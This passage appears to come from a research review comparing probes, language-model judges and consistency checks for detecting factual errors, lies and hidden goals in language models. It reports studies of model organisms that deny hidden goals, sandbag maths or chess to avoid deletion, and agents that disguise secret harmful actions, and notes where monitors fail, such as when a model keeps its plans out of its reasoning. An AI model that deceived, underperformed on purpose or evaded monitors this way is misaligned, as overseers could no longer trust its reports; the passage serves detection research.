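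A single geometric number is much less dependable than the combination. A probe given only one number can learn little except whether a high value means a right or a wrong answer, and Srey and colleagues found that this relationship could reverse between datasets. The ranking of the inputs also changed on Gemma-3-12B, although raw activations and attention again lost most of their advantage on different types of question.

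Small neural networks improved results from some weak inputs but generally transferred worse than linear probes. Label quality mattered more than classifier complexity. On SciQ, labels based on word overlap with the reference answer agreed with a human annotator in only about 55% of cases, compared with 94% for labels from a language-model judge. Probes trained on the judge's labels also did better.

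### When the probe recognises the task

Dubanowska and colleagues found a more severe failure: a probe can easily use the type of task as a shortcut. They had already shown that a rule based only on task type nearly matched ReDeEP on RAGTruth. The data-to-text prompts contain structured data in JSON format, and a linear probe on Llama-2-7B's activations recognised these prompts with an AUROC of 1.0.

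A logistic regression trained to detect hallucinations scored 0.80 on the whole of RAGTruth, compared with 0.73 for ReDeEP. It scored only 0.64 to 0.69 within single tasks, where recognising the task doesn't help. Dubanowska and colleagues took five detectors, including ReDeEP, SAPLMA and the logistic regression, from RAGTruth to the question-answering dataset SQuAD, where all five scored between 0.48 and 0.55.

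Dubanowska and colleagues conclude that generalisation to new data is "currently out of reach". Later results from Srey and colleagues contradict this for datasets of the same type. The experiment may also have been an unusually difficult test for the probes, since Dubanowska and colleagues mostly used the layers and settings that did best on the whole of RAGTruth. Those settings may be the best for recognising the task, and others might have transferred better. The experiment still shows that a good score on a mixed dataset is weak evidence that a probe can detect errors on other datasets.

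### How many labels a probe needs

On short answers, Srey and colleagues found only modest gains from using more than 128 to 256 labelled examples. In a harder setting they tested, models wrote texts of up to 512 tokens about people, cities, films and other subjects. One language model split the texts into individual claims, and another labelled each claim true or false.

On biographies, a probe on Qwen-3-8B's last activation needed about 128 labelled claims to match semantic entropy, which scored 0.72 with five samples and no labels. The probe scored 0.65 with 64 labels, 0.72 with 128 and 0.78 with 256. On eight other sets of claims, the probe averaged 0.62 even with 256 labels, while semantic entropy averaged 0.67.

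Shamsi (2026), in *Density Ridge Selective Prediction for LLM and VLM Hallucination Detection*, proposes a geometric method for cases where labels are scarce. It uses 200 calibration questions with five answers each, and works as follows:

1. Follow the last-layer activation from token to token as the model writes an answer, and reduce this path to six numbers, such as its average curvature and step length.
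2. Take the correct calibration answers and find the ridge, a curve through the six-dimensional space along which these answers lie most densely.
3. Score a new question by the average distance of its five answers from the ridge. A larger distance suggests an error.

The ridge had a higher AUROC than its rivals in all seven published combinations of model and dataset, by 0.03 to 0.20. With Mistral-7B on HaluEval, for example, it scored 0.97, compared with 0.91 for the log-probability of the answer. Semantic entropy was tested in only one of the seven, where it scored 0.74, compared with 0.82 for the log-probability and 1.00 for the ridge.

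These results don't show that geometry is the best choice when labels are scarce. The method needs correctness labels to build the ridge, and 200 questions with five answers each supply up to 1,000, far more than Srey and colleagues' probes needed. The published comparison doesn't include an ordinary supervised probe. Each test set has only 60 questions, and different ridge variants performed best on different datasets, so part of the lead could come from choosing the variant by its test score. Shamsi also kept only questions that the model answered correctly several times, which excludes those it reliably gets wrong.

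### Giving output signals the same labels

Comparing a trained probe with an untrained probability score gives the probe an unfair advantage, because only the probe has been fitted to labels. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) removed this advantage by fitting both to the same labels. However, they were trying to detect a model's sensitivity to irrelevant details in physics problems, which is related to factual error but not the same.

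One problem asks for the kinetic energy of an object with a given mass and speed, and also mentions the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly whatever the area was, but its log-probability for the correct answer fell by 1.03 when the area rose from 10 to 80 square metres. Mishra and colleagues built 155 such families of four prompts and used a computer algebra program to prove that the changing detail can't affect the answer. With x₀ for the first prompt, xⱼ for the others and y for the correct answer, a family's sensitivity is

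S = maxⱼ [log p(y | x₀) − log p(y | xⱼ)]

A family counts as sensitive if S is at least 0.5, meaning the probability falls by a factor of at least 1.65. Half of the 140 families labelled for Qwen2.5-7B were sensitive.

They then tried to predict which families were sensitive. The linear probe reads the last prompt token at layer 18, averaged over the four prompts, before the model has written anything. They compared it with eight predictors that don't use activations. The published AUROCs include the following:

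| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | 0.760 |
| Token entropy, fitted to the labels | 0.727 |
| Nine measurements such as entropy and prompt length, fitted together | 0.705 |
| Comparing the outputs for two of the prompts | 0.668 |
| Classifier on the words of the prompt | 0.651 |
| Classifier on the written reasoning | 0.599 |
| Language-model judge | 0.480 |

Self-consistency across sampled answers also scored below the probe. Mishra and colleagues tested the probe's lead over token entropy by randomly resampling the families 10,000 times and scoring both predictors on each resample. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.074 to 0.141, so it's unclear from this experiment which is better. Adding activations to the nine other measurements raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the interval for that gain also included zero, though barely. At a false-positive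 rate of 10%, this combination missed 71% of the sensitive families, while token entropy alone missed 64%.

The probe's score is probably somewhat too high, because layer 18 was chosen as the best of 28 layers on the same families used to score it. On Llama-3.1-8B, a related probe worked best on the input vectors, before any layer had processed them, so it was picking up the wording of the problem. The study is more useful as a lesson in comparing detectors than as evidence about factual errors. Without the fitted entropy score, the probe would have appeared to beat the output-based predictors by a wide margin.

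Token entropy doesn't always come this close. In Srey and colleagues' tests on short answers, a fitted entropy score averaged 0.58, compared with about 0.82 for raw activations. Many of those answers were the word "Answer" followed by a letter or a yes or no, and averaging entropy over such predictable tokens may have weakened the signal.

### Where each family leads

Srey and colleagues' test on longer texts gives the best comparison of labels, accuracy and compute, because it scores every method on the same sets of claims. The table averages the AUROCs for Qwen-3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, with each detector fitted and used on the same model. For the probes trained on biographies, the biography results show performance on a familiar kind of text.

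| Method | Labels needed | Biographies | Eight other sets | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on last activation | 256 biography claims | 0.73 | 0.59 | very little |
| Probe on lookback ratio | 256 biography claims | 0.74 | 0.61 | very little |
| Probe on internal variance | 256 biography claims | 0.73 | 0.63 | very little |
| Probe on last activation | about 7,000 short answers | 0.55 | 0.57 | very little |
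| Probe on internal variance | about 7,000 short answers | 0.72 | 0.64 | very little |
| Token entropy | none | 0.71 | 0.65 | very little |
| Semantic entropy | none | 0.71 | 0.64 | five samples |
| EigenScore | none | 0.65 | 0.58 | five samples |

The score of the probe on the last activation fell by 0.14 when it moved from biographies to the other sets. Token entropy isn't fitted to biographies, yet its score also fell by 0.06, so the change of subject doesn't explain the probe's whole drop. The other sets may be harder, or their labels less reliable, since the judge had reference texts only for the first set of biographies. That leaves a drop of roughly 0.08 attributable to training the probe on a different subject.

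Supervised probes outperform other approaches when their training labels come from the same kind of task and answer as the cases they will check. The advantage can be large, as with calls to software tools in *OpenHalDet*, but it isn't guaranteed. On Llama-3.1-8B, token entropy scored 0.76 on biographies, while the probe on the last activation scored only 0.66, even though it was trained on biographies.

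When suitable labels don't exist, token entropy is the sensible starting point because the model already computes the probabilities. Semantic entropy needed five samples and was about as accurate on average. It scored 0.63 on Gemma's other sets, compared with 0.61 for token entropy, and 0.67 on Qwen's, compared with 0.68. Output-consistency checks are most useful when a service supplies only text, but they are sometimes the most accurate detectors even with full access to the model. On summaries by Llama-3.2-3B, a version of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.70, while no other detector exceeded 0.63.

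Geometric scores that use no labels rarely detect errors best. EigenScore beat the other methods on code written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only by 0.01. The normal values of these scores also differ between subjects, which is a further problem. Geometry is more useful as a compact input to a supervised probe for unfamiliar tasks. In the table, the internal-variance probe did almost as well on biographies when trained on short answers as when trained on biographies, while the last-activation probe fell from 0.73 to 0.55.

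A probe can also find errors using activations from a model that didn't write the text. Srey and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B's claims through the smaller Qwen3-4B and applied an internal-variance probe trained on the smaller model's short answers. It averaged 0.69 on the eight other sets, compared with 0.68 for the same kind of probe on Qwen3-8B's own activations. A probe can therefore detect factual errors well without detecting anything specific to the state of the model that made them.

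## Which approach detects lying and hidden intentions best?

No detector yet catches every kind of lie. A supervised probe can be very accurate on the kinds of lie it was trained on. A language model that reads the conversation does well when a lie contradicts common knowledge or the liar's own written reasoning. On unfamiliar kinds of lie, results range from nearly perfect to worse than guessing. The main studies don't test sampling-based consistency checks or label-free geometric monitors, so they can't be used to rank all three families.

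### A label that depends on belief

Researchers can label a factual error if they know the right answer, but to label a lie they also need to know what the model believes, because the same words can be a lie from one model and honest from another. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two model organisms that both deny having a certain hidden goal. Only one learned the goal in training, so only its denial is a lie.

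Hollinsworth and colleagues, most of them at FAR.AI, try to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements that a model believes are false, whether or not it intends to mislead anyone. They accept three kinds of evidence for the belief:

- *Context*: the conversation clearly states the fact that the model later contradicts, for example in the output of a software tool.
- *Neutral questioning*: the model gives a different answer once the smallest possible change to the prompt removes the pressure to lie.
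- *Training*: the model did well on training data that it could predict only by learning the fact.

A statement is a contextual falsehood if the conversation itself proves it false, and an introspective falsehood if the proof requires knowledge about the particular model. Contextual falsehoods are much easier to collect because the same label holds for every competent model that reads the conversation.

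Training a model to say something false does not establish that it is lying. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green lies only if it still believes otherwise, and it may instead have come to believe the claim or repeat it as a reflex. *Did you lie?*, a paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), surveyed seven families of model organisms with public weights and found limited evidence that these models hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. The builders of three of the families had checked only that the models behaved as intended.

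Better evidence is hard to get because proving that a model has a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can use only model organisms whose lies some method already exposes, so their tests may leave out the hardest cases.

### An early success and its threshold

Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) was an early positive result. It trained logistic regression probes on simple data, then tested them in more realistic situations where Llama-3.3-70B responds deceptively. The conference version, *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues), compares two training sets. One contrasts instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive, and the other consists of responses to simple role-play scenarios.

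They reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%. When the AISI researchers repeated the work for *Did you lie?*, they could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The probe scores a response by averaging over its tokens, so its threshold should be the value that 99% of harmless responses score below. The code instead pooled the tokens of all harmless responses and used the value that 99% of those tokens scored below. With the threshold set as the paper describes, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses.

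Pooling gives a 500-token response fifty times the weight of a 10-token one. If short harmless responses tend to have higher averages, the pooled threshold is too low for them and the true false-positive rate exceeds 1%. That would explain the difference. The corrected figure is still far better than guessing.

Later researchers found problems that a better threshold can't fix. In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report that such probes rely on spurious correlations and flag responses that aren't deceptive. They got better results by choosing the pair of training instructions to suit a specific type of deception. But when the AISI researchers trained Apollo's kind of probe on Natarajan and colleagues' more varied data, its median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

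*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) tested a range of methods on models that lie in different ways. The most successful were fine-tuning the model on general anti-deception data and prompting it to be honest. *Did you lie?* reports that probes like Apollo's did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Liars' Bench and lies about oneself

Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench in November 2025 to test detectors on a wider range of lies. According to *Literature Review*, a blog post about the benchmark, it contains 72,863 lies and honest responses in seven datasets, from versions of Gemma-3 27B, Llama-3.3 70B, Mistral-Small 24B and Qwen-2.5 72B. The benchmark sorts lies by subject and by cause. A lie can be about a fact about the world, such as the capital of France, or about the model itself, such as what it knows or can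 do. It can come from an instruction in the prompt or from a habit the model acquired in training.

Different detectors failed on different lies. A language-model judge did badly when a model lied about its own knowledge, for example by claiming not to know something harmful, because the conversation alone rarely shows whether such a claim is true. Linear probes trained on instructed lies missed many lies of other kinds. In many settings, Apollo-style probes and the classifier based on answers to unrelated follow-up questions both had a balanced accuracy close to 0.5.

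Some of these failures may come from wrong labels. One of the benchmark's organisms is supposed to believe that the user is male and deny knowing the user's gender. The blog post treats the model's advice on iron intake, which suits a man, as proof of the belief. But when the AISI researchers gave the organism new tasks in which the user's gender mattered, it assumed a male user in only 49% of cases. They also found wrong labels in the setting where models deny harmful knowledge. If the organism often doesn't hold the belief, a detector that reads its beliefs correctly will get a low score.

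Averages over the four models also combine results on different lies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains a separate probe for each model on lies from Liars' Bench and tests it in three other settings. Only Llama has data for all three. Gemma has data for one, and Mistral and Qwen have data for the other two.

### Training on a model's own lies

The detectors may have failed because they had learned from lies the model hadn't written itself. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a paper from a project connected to Anthropic's fellowship programme. They collected about 200,000 labelled responses from eight model families in 12 settings. In one setting, a chess program learns that playing too well will lead to its deletion, and then picks the worse of two moves. In another, a model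 representing a family denies a criminal conviction that it confirms when asked neutrally.

To label the responses, Hopkins and colleagues compared each answer given under pressure with the model's neutral answer, then had GPT-5, which could see the correct answers, review the contradictions as possible lies. The review changed about a quarter of the labels. They then fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to say whether they had lied, using half the kinds of lie for training and the other half for testing. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds used for training, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on the others, barely above what the same models achieved with a prompt alone. Combining more datasets did not help.

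Detectors transferred between similar lies. One trained on models that denied having a certain ability also caught models that underperformed at chess, and both behaviors involve a claimed inability. A detector trained on factual lies didn't work on role-play. These results support the earlier pessimism about detecting new kinds of lie and make it less likely that supplied training text was the main cause. But Hopkins and colleagues didn't test activation probes, which might transfer better.

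One result without fine-tuning was more hopeful. Qwen3-235B, given only a prompt, identified lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, though this may partly measure its ability to check facts. GPT-5, which labelled the responses, was instructed to count a response as a lie if it conflicted with the evidence or the correct answer, regardless of intent. The instructions excluded honest mistakes, but a large model could still match many of the labels just by knowing the answers. The labels are also uncertain, since GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the kind of lie, and at most ten cases of each kind were compared.

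In some settings there may be no hidden belief to find. Hopkins and colleagues showed models multiple-choice examples in which the starred option was always right, then starred one option in a new question. Models often chose the starred option and justified it with facts about the subject. The researchers count this as a lie about the model's reasoning, but they acknowledge that the model may have no access to the cause of its choice. In that case, it would have made up an explanation that it had no reason to disbelieve.

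### Organisms with verified beliefs

The AISI researchers tried to make the labels more trustworthy. They compared four detectors on lies that a prompt induces and lies that a model learned in training:

- Apollo's kind of probe, which averages over the tokens of the response.
- A follow-up probe, which reads the activation where the model answers whether it lied.
- A version of Pacchiardi and colleagues' classifier, which uses the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" for 50 unrelated questions.
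- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the model's written reasoning and its answer but not the system prompt, where an instruction to lie would stand.

The researchers tested prompted lies using trivia questions that a model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, plus 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying. They tested 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71, where 1 would mean that detection always improved with capability. On GLM 5.1, the best detector apart from the judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.91, which the researchers consider too low for confident claims about what a model believes.

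They then built 13 model organisms from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. For each one, they wrote a system prompt describing a hidden behaviour, had the model answer about 2,000 questions with this prompt, then removed the prompt and fine-tuned the model on lightly edited versions of those answers. One organism makes up academic citations about AI safety, and another does badly on maths questions in English but not in other languages. Each discusses its behaviour in its reasoning but denies it in its answers.

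To verify the beliefs, the researchers kept only responses whose reasoning clearly showed them. But the organisms had learned from written reasoning as well as answers, so they could have been repeating that reasoning. The researchers therefore also set new tasks that depend on the belief without mentioning it. For example, the French for "I was pleased" changes with the speaker's gender. The organisms with a belief about the user's gender acted on it in 60% of such cases when based on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when based on Qwen 3.6. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

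The table gives each detector's median score on prompted lies and on the organisms.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's kind of probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The follow-up probe had the best balanced accuracy of the three on the organisms, but its AUROC was the same as that of Apollo's kind of probe, so the two ranked responses about equally well. The gap in balanced accuracy arose mainly because a threshold set on ordinary responses suited the organisms better for the follow-up probe. Using labelled examples from the organisms to set the thresholds could probably have closed much of the gap.

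The researchers separated the effect of training from that of the subject by giving ordinary models the gender organisms' original system prompts, which made them behave the same way without fine-tuning. The follow-up probe then had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, while the Apollo-style probe and the unrelated questions stayed close to 0.5. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have caused the follow-up probe's decline, whereas the other two methods failed to detect this kind of lie even without it.

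The judge had by far the highest balanced accuracy on the organisms, at 0.82. But the judge reads the model's reasoning, and the researchers had discarded every response whose reasoning didn't reveal the belief. The score therefore shows that the judge can recognise a lie that the model plans openly in its reasoning. A model that kept its plans out of its reasoning would be a much harder test.

### More data and larger probes

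The AISI researchers suggested that probes might improve with more varied training data and activations from several layers. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried both. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 conversations in 28 groups, all labelled for contextual falsehoods or for falsehoods about well-known facts. About three quarters start from an existing conversation and add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a yes-or-no reply. Either reply can follow an honest or a deceptive answer, so a probe can't succeed just by recognising the word "yes" or an earlier false answer.

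They compared averaged linear probes with three larger designs that each use activations from six layers. Two of these, the covariance probe and the axial probe, also combine many tokens. The covariance probe, adapted from a method that the company Goodfire published, measures how features of the activations vary together across tokens. The axial probe is a small transformer that passes information between tokens and between layers.

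#### Catching agents in the act

In the main test, language models act as agents that use software tools. An agent might be asked to repay friends after a holiday. In some runs, its system prompt also contains a secret task, such as sending money to another account. In one run, the agent disguised this payment as resort fees. After each step, the researchers add a question about whether the agent did anything it shouldn't have, and compare the probe's scores for the two possible replies.

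The table shows results on BashArena, a set of tasks on computer systems. Each cell gives the recall at a 1% false-positive rate, followed by the AUROC. The text monitors read the agent's actions but not its reasoning or system prompt.

| Agent | Covariance probe | Claude Haiku 5.5 as monitor | Agent monitoring itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.73 / 0.980 | 0.35 / 0.976 | 0.42 / 0.957 |
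| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.66 / 0.972 | 0.51 / 0.967 | – / 0.866 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.92 / 0.991 | 0.48 / 0.967 | 0.76 / 0.978 |

The AUROCs of the probe and Claude Haiku differ by at most 0.024, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe detects up to twice as many hidden actions as Haiku. Nemotron detects none at this rate when it monitors itself. It gave the maximum suspicion score to just over 1% of harmless steps, so any threshold that flags steps at all exceeds the 1% limit. The researchers set all thresholds on the test data, so detection would probably be less accurate in real use.

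The probes have an advantage in this comparison because an agent's activations can carry information from its secret instructions, which the text monitors never see. This can't explain the whole result, because the probes also have to distinguish the hidden actions from earlier steps under the same instructions. But an agent that acquired a bad goal in training would have no such instructions for the probes to detect. On BashArena, the added question also asks specifically about a "hidden side task", because more general questions caused false alarms in long runs. In real use, nobody may know which kind of misconduct to ask about.

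This test measures detection of hidden actions more than hidden intentions. The agent has its secret task from the start, but the steps before it acts count as harmless, so a detector that recognised the intention early would lose points. The test also does not show that probes can predict misconduct, because the steps they have to flag already contain the harmful action or preparations for it.

On SHADE-Arena, another set of agent tasks, accuracy kept rising as the researchers used more of their dataset, up to its full size. Hopkins and colleagues had found no benefit from combining datasets, but they trained on at most six of 12 settings, while FIBS has 28 groups. The studies also used models of different sizes, which may matter because every probe in *Telling FIBS* did far worse on the smallest model of each family. The two teams trained different kinds of detector too, so it isn't clear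 which of these differences matters most.

#### Detecting hidden goals

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested seven of AISI's organisms and one of their own, all based on Qwen 3.6 27B. They asked each organism about its own hidden goal and about goals it doesn't have. The axial probe separated lies from honest denials with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight. It scored 0.81 and 0.83 for the two organisms with beliefs about the user's gender, and 0.63 for the maths organism.

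Most of these scores are well above the median of 0.75 that the AISI researchers reported for their probes. As a baseline, Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the log-probabilities of the two replies to "Did you respond truthfully?" without using activations. This self-report score had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the axial probe. Much of the improvement may come from the question and the comparison of two fixed replies rather than from the probe's design. On agent tasks, however, the best probe caught more hidden actions than the self-report score at a false-positive rate of 1%.

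Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the maths organism may have scored low because it does not believe it has the hidden goal when someone asks about it. As evidence, they report that the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. Yet the AISI researchers had their strongest evidence of a belief for this organism, because on 94% of new maths questions its reasoning mentioned underperforming. Both findings could be correct if the belief is active while the model does maths and inactive when it answers questions about itself. But if a detector's failure counts as evidence that the model had no belief, no test could show that the detector misses lies.

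FAR.AI's own organism shows how much this can depend on context. It steers business customers towards an invented cloud provider and denies doing so, but behaves normally for users of the free version. The axial probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers at a false-positive rate of 2%. When free users asked about the goal, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a persona for free users that doesn't believe it has the goal. Earlier role-play experiments also found that truth probes' readings change with the persona. An audit that never triggers the harmful persona could therefore miss the goal.

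The probes also did well at detecting false answers that models developed in China gave to 90 politically sensitive questions. All four designs had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. But the researchers used only answers that a judge had rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, so the result is weak evidence of how well the probes detect partly misleading answers.

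### A competition between text and activations

In July 2026, a competition called Aletheia's Quest directly compared the two kinds of access. In the black-box track, detectors could read the conversation, question the suspect model and use a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as a judge. In the white-box track, they could also use the suspect model's activations and token probabilities. EleutherAI entered both tracks and published the results on the two validation datasets, Iris and Notus. The table gives AUROCs averaged over models from the Qwen, Gemma and Nemotron families.

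| Detector | Track | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, organisers' version | black-box | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Unrelated questions | black-box | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Mean-pooled probe | white-box | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Probe with a follow-up question | white-box | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| AISI's follow-up probe | white-box | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| EleutherAI's entry | black-box | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| EleutherAI's entry | white-box | 0.99 | 0.90 |

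None of the organisers' detectors did much better than guessing on Notus, but EleutherAI's black-box entry did. Its judge first answers the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply, and rewrites the reply as a plain list of claims. It then decides twice whether the reply is deceptive, with the order of the two options reversed the second time. Under its instructions, a single false claim counts as deception, so the method works largely by checking facts.

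EleutherAI's white-box entry also uses the suspect model's opinion of the conversation, which it gets with a prompt that presents the conversation as another model's work. It uses an activation probe only when the conversation includes tool calls and the judge finds no claims to check, so its small lead is not evidence that probes are better than reading the text. On the last day, another team overtook EleutherAI in both tracks, scoring about 0.95 and 0.97. All these scores come from validation data on which teams could test new versions every half hour, and the organisers had not yet announced the results on the hidden test data.

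EleutherAI also found that a judge can detect some lies that leave no trace in the text. It chose 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then paired all 120 with the same reply claiming not to know the answer. Three judges separated the false denials from the honest ones with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Whether the judge model could answer the question was a better predictor, at about 0.82. Different models can answer many of the same questions, so a judge can use its own ability to answer as an estimate of another model's.

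EleutherAI's experiment shows that black-box methods can detect some lies about general knowledge. Hollinsworth and colleagues' claim that these methods fail by design on introspective falsehoods is therefore too strong for such lies. The claim is more plausible for a hidden goal that only one model has, because a judge's own knowledge would not help detect it.

Text-based detectors can also score well for the wrong reason. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, by Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, tested classifiers that detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, from numerical representations of the text. The classifiers had learned to recognise which model wrote the text, so they caught 89% of cases when different models had written the test responses but 2% when one model had written them all.

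### Why detection transfers between some lies and not others

After the competition, EleutherAI ran five of its linear probes on 28 sets of examples. Each probe did very well on some sets but ranked honest responses as more deceptive than lies on at least one. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation, which is that a model has several truth directions, some that work for many kinds of statement and some that work for only one. On this account, a probe trained on one kind of lie picks up a mixture of these directions, and how well it detects other kinds depends on which directions are in the mixture.

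Probes were trained on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of true and false statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgments. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others, and on some earlier tests of deception such as concealed insider trading. Their AUROC was only about 0.55 on two other kinds of lie, including sycophantic lying, in which the model changes its answer to match the user's opinion.

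The other reversed the user's expectations. The prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so Ying and colleagues count a true statement as the lie. Whether that is lying is debatable. A probe that tracked only truth would score close to 0, and one that tracked only whether the model did what the user expected would score close to 1. A score of 0.55 suggests that the probes respond to some of both, or to neither.

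To predict transfer, Ying and colleagues compare the weight vectors of two probes. With w_A and w_B for the weights and Σ for the covariance matrix of the test activations, their measure is

similarity = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Unlike cosine similarity, the new measure gives little weight to directions in which the activations hardly vary. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 4 and 0.25, and two probes have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). The weight vectors are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0. The new measure is (4 − 0.25)/(4 + 0.25) = 0.88, because both probes' scores depend mostly on the first coordinate. The low cosine similarities that Lee and colleagues found between hallucination directions may therefore make the probes look more different than they are.

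The measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for cosine similarity. The high figure is less surprising given that the formula equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of those probes was trained on that kind of data and is nearly always right on it, so a probe whose scores agree with it will also do well. The measure also requires a probe for the new kind of lie, so it can't be used to predict transfer to a kind that has no labels.

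Fine-tuning models for chat seems to separate sycophancy from other kinds of falsehood. Probes trained on other statements detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the original versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. This fits the AISI result that a follow-up probe works on prompted lies but less well when fine-tuning produces the same behaviour.

A probe trained on all the kinds of lie together did well on every one. Broad training data can therefore help, as it did for FAR.AI's probes. But the experiment tested this probe only on kinds of lie it was trained on, so it doesn't show that the same direction would detect a new kind, which a monitor for hidden intentions would have to do.

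### How far a three-way comparison is possible

Almost all the activation methods in these studies are supervised probes. The published comparisons don't include measures of spread, path or distance from normal behaviour. The closest evidence comes from the earlier work on "quirky" models, in which a label-free distance measure often detected when the model was following an unreliable rule. But a model can follow such a rule without believing that its answer is false. Anthropic's tests of unsupervised probes found no consistently good method, and they also dealt mainly with correctness rather than lying.

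True consistency checks are also missing. The detector based on unrelated questions doesn't compare answers with one another, and ordinary resampling can't expose a lie that the model repeats every time. A more suitable check would be to ask the model the question again without the pressure to lie and compare the two answers.

The studies use this comparison to produce their labels. Hopkins and colleagues, the AISI test of prompted lies and Aletheia's Quest all count a response as a lie if it contradicts what the model says in a neutral setting. Such a check would get nearly perfect scores on these datasets by definition, so the datasets can't show how well it works. In practice, someone also has to recognise the source of the pressure to remove it, and a model trained to deny its goal in every conversation would still pass.

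The best method tested so far depends on the available evidence. When a model reasons openly before it answers, a judge that reads the reasoning did best in the AISI tests, though the selection of cases favoured it. For lies about public facts, a judge that checks claims without using activations did nearly as well as the best white-box entries in Aletheia's Quest. For hidden actions by large agents, FAR.AI's probes caught the most at a low false-positive rate and cost much less to run than text monitors. For hidden goals, the same probes did no better on average than comparing the probabilities of two replies.

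To include the other two families, researchers would need lies that were labeled without comparing answers or reading the model's reasoning. Model organisms whose training demonstrably gave them a goal are the most promising source. All the detectors would have to score the same responses, including further samples and answers to questions repeated in a neutral setting. The geometric monitors would also need a set of ordinary responses from the same organism.

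## Is the same state encoded the same way in different models?

Researchers usually fit a separate linear probe for each model. They could reuse a probe unchanged only if both models encoded the state in the same coordinates, so that one weight vector worked for both. Showing that a probe can be trained to read the state in each model doesn't establish this. Neither does finding that the state has a similar structure in both, such as the same number of dimensions at a similar depth.

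### What a rotation does to a probe

Suppose model A's activations have two coordinates, and model B's activations are the same points rotated by 90°, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). A probe fitted on model A has weights w = (1, 0), so its score is the first coordinate.

| State | Activation in A | Score | Activation in B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | (2, 1) | 2 | (−1, 2) | −1 |
| Present | (2, −1) | 2 | (1, 2) | 1 |
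| Absent | (−2, 1) | −2 | (−1, −2) | −1 |
| Absent | (−2, −1) | −2 | (1, −2) | 1 |

The probe separates the groups perfectly in A, but in B both groups score −1 and 1, so the AUROC is 0.5. Model B has lost no information, since a new probe with w = (0, 1) is perfect there. The rotation also preserves the geometry. With R for the rotation and a and b for any two activations,

(Ra)·(Rb) = a·b

so all lengths, distances and angles between activations stay the same.

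An engineer could rotate a real language model's residual stream, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and get exactly the same text, leaving aside some rescaling. There is therefore little reason to expect two models trained from different random starting weights to end up with the same coordinates. The number of coordinates can also differ. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has 3,584 and Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096.

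A smaller rotation may not reduce the old probe's accuracy. After a rotation by θ, the probe's score for a text is x cos θ − y sin θ. In the example, the AUROC stays at 1.0 until θ reaches about 63°, then drops to 0.75, and reaches 0.5 at 90°. If the second coordinate were ±0.1 instead of ±1, the AUROC would stay at 1.0 up to about 87°. The loss in accuracy therefore depends on both the angle and how much the activations vary in the direction that the state's direction has turned towards.

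### Can a probe read the state in every model?

A probe can seem to read an internal state when it only recovers the model's confidence, which the token probabilities already show. Researchers measured this overlap in 2026 by training probes to predict the loss on each token of ordinary text. The loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. They then removed the part of the probe's signal that confidence could explain. With r for the rank correlations between the probe's score p, the loss l and the model's lack of confidence c, the standard formula for what remains is

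r(pl without c) = (r_pl − r_pc · r_lc) / √((1 − r_pc²)(1 − r_lc²))

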